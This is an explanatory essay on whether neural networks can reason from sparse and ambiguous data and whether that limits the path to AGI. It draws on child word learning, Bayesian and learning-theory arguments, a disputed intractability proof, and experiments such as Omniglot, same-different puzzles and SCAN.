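# Can neural networks reason from sparse and ambiguous data, and is this a core obstacle to artificial general intelligence?

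## The claim, its terms and its premises

Young children can learn a new word from one or two uses of it. In 1978 the psychologists Carey and Bartlett introduced three-year-olds to "chromium" as the name of a colour by asking them, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Seven to ten days later, 8 of the 19 children could still pick out the right item from nine, according to Wojcik's *Remembering New Words* (2013). Such memories are weak, though. In a later experiment that Wojcik reviews, about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word straight after the lesson, just over 30% a week later and just over 10% after a month. Quick learning also seems to come with practice. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler who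 hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo may repeat it the next day.

In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) imagine a child who hears three sentences, including "Susie learned to ski last winter", without any pictures. The child can work out that "ski" is a verb for sliding down snowy mountains and start using it. To do the same, a computer program would have to infer the word's part of speech and meaning from those three sentences, choose that meaning over others that also fit, such as sledging, and then use the word correctly in sentences unlike the three.

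Critics of artificial neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, have long argued that these networks reason badly from sparse and ambiguous data. They say that networks need far more data than people do and fail on problems unlike those in their training. They conclude that networks by themselves cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as those of a human mind.

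### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten 7. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of its connections, called weights, then combines them and passes the result on. The last layer gives an answer, such as "7". Training is the search for good weights. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the error on an example, and the program then changes all the weights slightly. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. When the network has layers between input and output, this method is usually called "deep learning".

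A language model such as ChatGPT goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, the largest stage, it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a way of using computing power to manufacture data in the form of good examples. It works only when the model already has some chance of finding the right answer, so, according to Patel, companies also need vast numbers of worked examples from human experts.

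During in-context learning, the network uses examples or an explanation that the user puts in the prompt to produce its answer, and its weights do not change. A model that is given the three "ski" sentences in a prompt and then uses the word correctly has learned it in this sense, though it does not retain what it learned once the sentences are no longer in the prompt.

### Sparse data, ambiguous data and three abilities

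Data are sparse when there are few examples relative to the number of rules that could explain them. Suppose a child knows ten animals and wants to find out which of them a new word covers. Ten animals form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible groups, and three examples of the word still leave 2⁷, or 128. Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011), in *How to Grow a Mind*, explain how a learner can narrow the possibilities. If words name only the branches of a family tree, such as horses or all animals, ten animals leave nine candidates before the child hears any examples. Researchers call such a restriction an inductive bias, or prior, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others before seeing the data.

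Data are ambiguous when they fit two or more explanations that differ on new cases. If three different horses, none of them a Clydesdale, are each labeled "horse", the word could mean "all horses", "all animals" or "all horses except Clydesdales", an example from Tenenbaum and colleagues. Sparse data are usually ambiguous, but plentiful data can be too. A million photographs of horses would still fit the meaning that excludes Clydesdales if no Clydesdale appeared in them.

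Disputes about networks and sparse data often run together three abilities:

- learning from scratch from little data, with random weights at the start;
- learning a new task quickly after a great deal of training on other things;
- reasoning soundly when the evidence fits several answers, which includes noticing that it does, and asking or holding back when nothing decides between them.

Driving shows how easily they get mixed up. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, Patel notes, while Waymo and Tesla have needed far more data to train their cars. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the teenager already has nearly two decades of general experience. The comparison is therefore between a person who learns quickly after long training and a network that learns from scratch. Steven Byrnes, one of the researchers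 whose views the essay discusses, answers in the comments that the gap remains even when the comparison is made fair, because no known general learning program could take in 18 years of varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author concedes that a few ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

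Quick learning does not always require a huge amount of data, either. Wang and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on 5.8 million words or word-pieces of speech to children, roughly what a child hears in a year. They arranged much of it as exercises in which the network had to learn one new word from a few sentences. When tested on choosing which of four new words belonged in a sentence, the networks were right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a language model with vastly more pretraining, reached 71%. The test covered only one narrow skill, but the result suggests that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount.

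### How the argument took shape

Tenenbaum and colleagues began a 2011 paper by asking, "How do our minds get so much from so little?" They answered that if a mind goes beyond the data, some other source of information must make up the difference. They identified that source as abstract background knowledge, which people combine with evidence roughly as Bayesian inference (the mathematics of updating beliefs) prescribes. They objected to the form this knowledge takes in neural networks. They thought a network's weights could at best approximate the trees and causal maps that people seem to use, and would build them up slowly from many experiences. Their theory is about human minds, however, and they made no prediction about what networks can never do.

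In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues turned the contrast into a challenge for engineers. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes. After about 924 hours of play, a well-known network scored less than 10% as high as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached up to 96% of the professional's score, but still needed far more play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes. People can also take on a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining.

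A reviewer objected that the human players had years of experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: "People never start completely from scratch". They wanted machines to have an early grasp of physics and of other people's goals, causal models of the world, and the ability to recombine known parts and to learn how to learn. They also thought future networks might acquire all this, so they were not arguing against networks as such.

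Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, asked readers to consider a "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether they have one. By contrast, deep learning at the time had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus thought this reflected a more general fault in neural networks, which interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate beyond them.

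He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks correctly copied even numbers, including new ones, but failed on odd ones; for 15 they gave 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the training data were ambiguous. They fitted "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" equally well. People take the first rule for granted. The networks lacked that prior, so training them on more even numbers would not have helped them find the rule.

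Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Since data are finite, he concluded that AGI would need different kinds of solutions, and proposed combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols. He has held this view since, and in a later essay, *Breaking news*, he grants that networks generalise to some degree but adds, "There will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." Tenenbaum has also moved towards a mixed design. At a symposium that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in November 2025, he proposed combining networks with symbolic reasoning and probabilistic inference in a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child.

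### The premises, and what would count against them

None of these works sets the whole argument out step by step, though Marcus comes close. It can be put like this:

1. General intelligence requires learning and reasoning from sparse, ambiguous data.
2. Neural networks alone cannot do this robustly.
3. More data, larger networks or further training cannot make up for it.

Therefore neural networks alone will not reach AGI.

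Premise 1 would be false if a system could meet the definition of AGI and still learn badly from a few examples. Whether such a system is conceivable depends on the definition.

A network would count against premise 2 if it learned unfamiliar tasks from about as many examples as people need, still solved them when the wording or size of the problem changed, and recognised when the evidence did not settle the answer. The word "robustly" makes the premise hard to refute with one striking success, since the task may resemble something in the training data. Isolated mistakes are also weak support for the premise, because people make them too. The word "alone" is also hard to apply. When a language model writes a program and runs it to solve a puzzle, ordinary symbolic software has done part of the work, and researchers disagree about how much of the credit belongs to the network.

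Premise 3 concerns a trend. It would be in difficulty if successive networks, with only more data, size or training, kept closing the gap to people on problems that nobody had written when their training ended. A levelling-off well short of human performance would support it. Patel offers an argument for it from scaling laws, the formulas that relate a network's prediction error to its size and its data:

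error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Making N infinite removes the middle term and leaves the last one unchanged. Using published constants, Patel calculates that even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less text to reach the same error, while he puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times. This is a good reason to doubt that size alone will close the gap. It is a weaker reason to doubt that other changes in training could, because the constants describe one training recipe and the formula covers error at predicting text, not how fast a trained network learns a new task.

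Each new batch of training data makes some unfamiliar problems familiar, and Patel thinks recent progress has come mainly from this. If the unfamiliar problems that matter eventually run out, premise 3 fails in practice, even though the networks learn no more efficiently than before. Marcus's outliers are the reason to think these problems will not run out. Researchers who surveyed reasoning failures, interviewed in Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* in April 2026, take an intermediate position. They doubt that data and scale will be enough on their own, but regard networks as clearly part of the way to AGI.

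The premises also have to be about the same ability. The Frostbite example is evidence about learning from scratch, but general intelligence may only require learning quickly after long training, which is how adults learn most things. "General intelligence" in premise 1 must mean the same as "AGI" in the conclusion.

### Three definitions of AGI

ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle and game tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The definition follows François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by the efficiency of learning. This definition makes premise 1 almost necessarily true, because people acquire many skills from a few examples, and a system that acquires them as efficiently must do so too. How to measure efficiency is still open to argument. With software that preserved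 its reasoning between steps, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. That count leaves out everything the model had learned in training. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), including Marcus, compare a system with a well-educated adult. They give equal weight to ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, and call a system AGI only if it scores 100%. One of the ten is "on-the-spot reasoning", which includes discovering a rule from instances and inferring an unstated rule from feedback, so a full score does require some reasoning from sparse data. But the definition doesn't limit how much data the system was trained on beforehand.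 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that the list measures breadth across domains rather than generalisation beyond the training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025, it got 57% overall, with 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning and none for storing new long-term memories, so by their measure its larger deficit was in memory.

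OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's AGI mission without defining the term. Under the Charter's definition, it doesn't matter how the systems acquired their skills, and premise 1 becomes an open question about the nature of work. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be a hopeless trainee, as Patel remarks, but a network can do it once and use what it learned in billions of sessions. If most valuable work consists of common tasks, training can cover them one after another. But some jobs bring problems every day that are far from anything in the data. Patel counts software engineering among these, and would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

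Neural networks could also lead to AGI indirectly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's methods need very large amounts of data, but expects AI to become good enough at AI research to invent a learner that needs no more examples than a person does. The weakness would then delay AGI but not prevent it. Whether neural networks alone had achieved AGI would depend on what kind of system the new learner was.

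## What theory says about learning from few examples

Examples alone never determine the rule behind them, for any kind of learner. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no to every string of seven binary digits, and it sees the right answers for 64 of the 128 strings. Each of the other 64 answers could still be yes or no, so 2⁶⁴ rules, about 18 billion billion, fit the examples. Only one of them is right about all the unseen strings. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used this task to compare neural networks with a learner that picked at random among the rules that fit. On the 64 unseen strings, the random learner did no better than guessing.

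The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, extends this result to every possible learner. If two strings are unseen, their correct answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. A learner that predicts yes-yes gets two, one, one and none right in these four cases, an average of one, and every other prediction has the same average. In general, every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen cases right across all possible yes-or-no problems.

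The average treats all target rules as equally likely, and the theorem's conclusion depends on that assumption. If it were true, the answers a learner had seen would carry no information about the others. People would then do as badly as networks, so the theorem gives no reason to think networks learn worse than people. A second version drops the assumption but shows only that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

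Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the assumption is false of the real world. They measure how simple data are by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, but fewer than 1 in 500,000 strings have a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string itself. A problem picked at random from all possible problems will therefore almost always have no pattern to learn. To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct answers in collections of pictures and in tables of data. The answers for the pictures and for most of the tables took up much less space than random answers would.

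They also found that networks lean towards simple patterns. In one experiment, they turned each row of tables on subjects such as flight delays and advert clicks into a picture, then trained a type of network designed for photographs on these pictures. It still predicted well. In another, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate short sequences with random weights, before any training. It produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones. So the no-free-lunch theorem is a poor argument against general-purpose learning programs. But a shared lean towards simplicity may not be enough for a network to learn from three or four examples, as people sometimes do.

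### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule gives an exact way to combine a prior with evidence. For a possible rule h and a set of examples X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / P(X)

P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the rule before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if the rule is true. P(X) is the same for every rule, so it cancels out when the learner compares two rules.

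Tenenbaum used a game to study how people learn from few examples. A computer program accepts whole numbers that satisfy a hidden rule, such as "x is odd" or "x is between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which others the program would accept. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) summarise the judgements of 20 people. When the only example was 16, their guesses ranged over many numbers. After 16, 8, 2 and 64 they settled on powers of two, and after 16, 23, 19 and 20 they chose numbers near 20.

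The likelihoods explain why three more examples made such a difference. For numbers up to 100, "powers of two" covers six numbers, from 2 to 64, while "even numbers" covers 50. If the program picks at random among the numbers it accepts, it will pick 16 with probability 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second. One example favours powers of two by a factor of 50/6, or about 8, and four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. The size principle, as a Gureckis Lab course page calls it, is that among the rules that fit, the advantage of smaller ones over larger ones grows exponentially with the number of examples.

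These figures leave out the priors. Suppose a player initially considers "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two". After seeing 16, the player should still slightly favour even numbers. After all four examples, the odds are about 480 to 1 for powers of two, so a moderate difference in priors soon stops mattering.

But without a prior, the same arithmetic would lead to absurd conclusions. The rule "16, 8, 2, 64 and nothing else" covers only four numbers, so its likelihood is about 5 times that of "powers of two" (6/4 to the fourth power). The likelihood of "powers of two except 32" is also higher, by a factor of about 2. People ignore such rules because they find them implausible from the start. The Gureckis Lab's version of the game has a similar restriction, considering only 34 mathematical rules and 5,050 unbroken ranges of numbers out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets.

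The conclusion also depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and then says which ones the program accepts, 16 is certain to get a yes under either rule, so the smaller rule loses its advantage. To reason well from sparse data, a learner therefore needs sensible priors and a correct idea of how its examples were chosen. Neither requirement rules out a neural network, and some researchers describe in-context learning as an approximation to Bayesian inference.

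### How many examples are enough

A simple calculation shows how much data a narrower bias can save. Suppose a learner considers a finite set H of rules, one of which is correct, and discards each rule that disagrees with an example. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule will agree with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Since H contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

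m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples.

In the task with seven binary digits, a learner with a narrow bias might consider only rules that depend on a single digit, such as answering yes whenever the third digit is 1, or yes whenever it is 0. There are 14 such rules. A learner with no bias would consider all 2¹²⁸ possible rules. The table gives the number of examples that guarantees at most 10% errors with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), for strings of seven digits and of 20.

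| Length of string | Rules considered | Number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | answer depends on one digit | 14 | 57 |
| 7 digits | any rule | 2¹²⁸ | 918 |
| 20 digits | answer depends on one digit | 40 | 67 |
| 20 digits | any rule | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |

Lengthening the strings barely changes the figures for the learner with the narrow bias. The unbiased learner's figures are larger than the number of possible strings (128 and about a million), so the guarantee is of no use until the learner has seen almost every case. When Mingard and colleagues let the random learner choose from increasingly complex rules in their experiments, its error rate rose in proportion to ln|H|, as the formula implies.

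A narrow bias reduces the number of examples a learner needs only if the bias is right. If the answer depends on two digits, the learner with 14 rules will never find the correct rule, however many examples it gets. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so it would not have covered the networks that Marcus trained on even numbers and tested on odd ones.

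The formula also helps with a simpler argument against machine learning. In *Machine Learning*, an article on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, Saba points out that some knowledge has to be exactly right, such as the fact that if a ball is in a bag and the bag is in a room, the ball is in the room. Saba argues that such truths cannot come from data, because learning with zero error requires infinitely many examples. In the formula, m does grow without limit as ε approaches zero, but ε need not be that small when the candidate rules differ clearly from one another. Any two of the 14 one-digit rules disagree on at least half of all strings, so ε = 0.5 is enough, and 12 examples give 95% confidence in a rule that makes no errors. Finite data cannot give complete certainty (δ = 0) to networks or to people. Saba thinks people are born knowing such truths. If so, they have a strong prior,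 and the question is whether networks can acquire a comparable one.

### Why the number of weights does not settle the matter

Large networks seem to have hardly any bias. A network with a million weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, has 2 to the power 16 million possible settings. If we treat all of these as equally likely, the formula gives a requirement of about 110 million examples. Yet networks with millions of weights learn to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, from only 50,000 training examples.

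Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains this with a version of the bound that gives each rule its own prior probability P(h). For n training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The guarantee now depends on the prior probability of the rule the network learns, rather than on the number of possible rules. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a rule, a network that compresses to a small file has a good guarantee, however many weights it has. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

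Wilson gives the example of a curve with 151 adjustable numbers, one for each power of x from 0 to 150, and a penalty that grows with the power. When the data points lie on a straight line, the best fit is the straight line, because it has the smallest penalty. When the points are pure noise, the curve bends to pass through all of them. The same model can fit anything and still favour simple answers. Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, so adding weights can strengthen the bias towards simplicity.

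Mingard and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the networks' bias while keeping their size fixed. For the seven-digit task, they built networks with ten layers of 40 units, varied only how widely the random starting weights were spread, and trained each network until it got all 64 training examples right. When the hidden rule was simple, networks with a narrow spread made far fewer mistakes on the unseen strings than networks with a wide spread. When the rule was very complex, both did poorly. The number of weights could not have caused the difference because it was the same in every network.

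The explanation is that the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra binary digit of complexity. In networks with a narrow spread of starting weights, each extra digit also roughly halved the probability that random weights would produce any particular rule, so the two effects cancelled out and simple rules kept a fair share of the total probability. Networks with a wide spread also favoured simple rules, and the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex rules. In tests with handwritten digits and small photographs, Mingard and colleagues similarly found that a wider spread led to more errors on new pictures.

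This is good evidence that networks have a useful prior before they see any data, and it removes one theoretical reason to think they must need enormous amounts of it. It does not show that their prior is as good as a person's. Mingard and colleagues tried to explain why networks generalise at all, not what makes one generalise better than another. They suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that arise during training.

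Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the rules. In Marcus's experiment, "copy every digit" seems simplest to a person, who sees one rule for the whole number. For a network that calculates each output digit separately, "always write 0" is a simpler rule for the last digit than "copy the last digit". A bias towards simplicity could therefore lead a network and a person to different answers from the same ambiguous data. Making them agree would require changing how the network represents the problem, or giving it other experience that favours the human description.

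### A claimed proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument, based on computing time, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The time needed to solve an intractable problem soon becomes astronomical as the problem grows.

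They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw unlimited, error-free examples of situations and of how people behave in them. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, and has to find a program of limited length that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. The method doesn't even have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and their proof that it is intractable goes as follows:

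1. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of binary digits, each with a yes or no answer. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning existed. One could run it several times on examples from the source and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, almost certainly, none does.
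4. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a feasible time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but behave very differently from people in a vast number of situations. They think rigorous testing will always expose the difference, and they extend the conclusion to particular abilities such as language, reasoning and perception.

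The weak point is step 3. The method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to whatever source Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that a method could work on human behaviour and fail on these other sources. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof uses none of this structure and requires only that a computer can produce examples from the source efficiently.

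Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The mathematics stays the same if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a large picture collection on which networks have done well since 2012, or even with whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is trivial to learn. The proof does establish that no feasible method can learn every rule that a fast program can compute, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result concerns all possible problems, and human behaviour may be one of the easier ones.

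Van Rooij and colleagues' result is not a lower limit on the real difficulty, although they describe it as one. They made the task easier by giving Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low target, but they also made it harder by allowing any data source.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, such as encrypting a message, and a learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might never work out the procedure. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. He adds that people may mostly follow known procedures, for which program code already exists and could be part of the training data. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" mathematically and allow for learners whose biases happen to suit human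 behaviour.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but Guerzhoy acknowledges that it does not show human-like behaviour is learnable. Even a sound proof would have given little support to the claim that neural networks in particular fall short, because it would apply to every method of learning from data, including those that combine networks with symbolic programs. It also would not have ruled out AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, because that definition does not require a system to behave like people. The predictions about decoys and rigorous tests may still be right, but they need separate evidence.

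### What written-out steps can and cannot do

Other theoretical results concern which rules a network can represent, meaning the rules that some setting of its weights would carry out. Most language models are transformers, networks that do a limited amount of calculation for each word or word-piece they produce. Goldblum and colleagues note that this limit prevents transformers from carrying out many simple procedures that would work on new cases. For example, a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few to carry out a thousand steps in order, such as following a ball through a thousand swaps of cups.

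Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit. The model can record where the ball is after each swap and use that record to work out the next position, so a longer problem gets more calculation. In theory, certain highly idealised networks can compute anything a computer can, as van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge. According to Goldblum and colleagues, real transformers fall short of this even with written steps, because they can take in only a finite amount of text. But ordinary computers also have finite memory, so in practice the limit on text matters only when the working for a problem is too long to fit.

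These results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or how many examples it will take. Goldblum and colleagues cite research in which transformers learned shortcuts that did not carry over to new cases. Written steps in the training data can also help, because they show the learner how to reach an answer and leave fewer rules that fit the examples. But a network may still learn steps that work only on problems like those it has seen.

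A neural network can fail to learn a rule from examples even when it is able to represent that rule. Mingard and colleagues trained networks that could represent all 2¹²⁸ rules for strings of seven binary digits, so the right weights always existed. When the hidden rule was very complex, the networks learned all 64 training examples perfectly but did poorly on the other 64 strings.

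## Experiments with small networks trained from scratch

Marcus could explain why the networks in the even-number experiment failed because he had chosen every example they saw. Many later researchers have worked the same way. They start with random weights, choose all the training data, and hold back cases on which the intended rule and its rivals give different answers. A large language model's training text may contain something like a test question, but researchers who train a small network this way can rule that out.

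When a small network trained from scratch fails, the cause can be its structure, the training procedure or the choice of examples. The most useful studies change one of these and keep the others the same.

### Learning a character from one example

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In its best-known test, the learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report in *The Omniglot challenge* that people have an error rate of 4.5%, and note that people might do better if they had a reason to take their time.

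The same three researchers had released Omniglot in 2015 together with a program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), that got 3.3% wrong. BPL represents each character as a set of instructions for drawing it. It was first trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, with recordings of how people drew them. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across a picture, got 13.5% wrong after training on pictures of the same characters.

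The table shows how error rates changed with later networks, and what happened when the learners had only five alphabets to study beforehand.

| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (2017), which practises on many one-example problems | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Network that compares parts of two drawings (2021) | 2.5% | 21% |
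| The same network, with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The network in the last two rows comes from *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021). After training on 30 alphabets, it made fewer mistakes than people. It made none when it could assume that the 20 drawings it had to identify all showed different characters, which let it match drawings to characters one to one.

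When trained on five alphabets, which Lake and colleagues consider closer to a person's experience, BPL kept most of its accuracy and the networks got much worse. Polis and Ilin then rotated every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treated the results as new characters, which cut the error from 21% to 4.9% without any new drawings. Lake and colleagues had already objected to this technique because most people know only one or a few alphabets and do not practise on thousands of characters. That is a good objection if the aim is to explain human learning. But the rotations also show that five alphabets contained enough information for nearly human accuracy, once the researchers trained the network to treat rotated characters as distinct.

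Besides recognition, the five tasks in the Omniglot challenge include drawing new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges trying to tell BPL's drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As of 2019, BPL was the only program that had attempted all five tasks. Its flexibility comes from knowledge about drawing, some of which Lake and colleagues built in by hand. BPL's results are good evidence that the right prior reduces the data a program needs, but weaker evidence about whether a network could acquire that prior.

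### Same or different?

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine convolutional networks on 23 puzzles drawn in plain black outlines. The networks did worse on puzzles that depended on whether shapes were the same than on puzzles that depended on where the shapes were. In the hardest puzzle, one shape had to be a mirror image of the other. People in an earlier study had learned this rule from about six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

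To find out why, Ricci and colleagues used pictures of two small square patterns for two different tasks. In the first, the network judged whether the squares were side by side or one above the other. In the second, it judged whether they were identical. The network learned the first task quickly in every run. On the second, more than half of the runs never did better than guessing when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training pictures. Enlarging the whole picture made the second task harder because the squares could then be in many more places, but enlarging the squares did not, although larger squares allow many more patterns. Ricci and colleagues inferred that the network was learning a separate comparison for each arrangement of the squares instead of one general rule.

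Researchers disagreed about whether this weakness was fundamental. Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* describes a network with 50 layers that scored above 90% on new pictures of the kind it had trained on. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers then found that small changes, such as thickening the outlines from one pixel to two, often cut networks' accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance. Puebla thought it very unlikely that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves: "They might be part of the solution if you add something else." Christina Funke, who had tested the 50-layer network, warned against claiming that such networks cannot learn the concept in general. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other researchers had cited the early failures to support roughly that claim.

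Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, got good results without adding anything to the network. They used ten kinds of shape, such as arrows and irregular polygons. With ordinary training, their networks mostly stayed close to 50%, even on new pictures of familiar kinds of shape. Gupta and colleagues then divided exactly the same pictures into exercises for meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems. Each exercise had three steps:

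1. A copy of the network trained briefly on four to ten labelled pictures with one kind of shape.
2. The copy judged three other pictures of that kind.
3. The program adjusted the original network's weights so that a copy trained in this way would do better on those three.

Details that help only with particular pictures are of little use in step 2, so this procedure favours features that carry over to new pictures. A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the familiar kinds of shape. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training, the network usually got about 95% right on that kind. It did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but still better than chance.

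The network and the pictures had not changed, so the ordinary training procedure had caused the failure. The new procedure still took about 10,000 exercises, whereas newborn ducklings, in an experiment that Ricci and colleagues cite, learned the concept of sameness from a single example.

### "Jump twice"

Same-different puzzles test whether a network can apply a known relation to new objects. A similar skill in language is using a known word in a new combination, which researchers call systematic generalisation. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Each command stands for a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk.

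Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. The best version, trained on a random 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. A network trained on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, still got 93% of the others right, but with about 210 commands accuracy fell to 5%.

They then changed which commands went into the training data. The networks saw "jump" only by itself, along with every command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". On commands like "jump twice", the best version scored 1.2%. When "turn left" instead appeared only by itself, the best score was 90%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised the score on the "jump" commands to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%.

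Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract rules such as "x twice means do x, then do x again". A person who knew that rule could apply it to a new verb without further examples.

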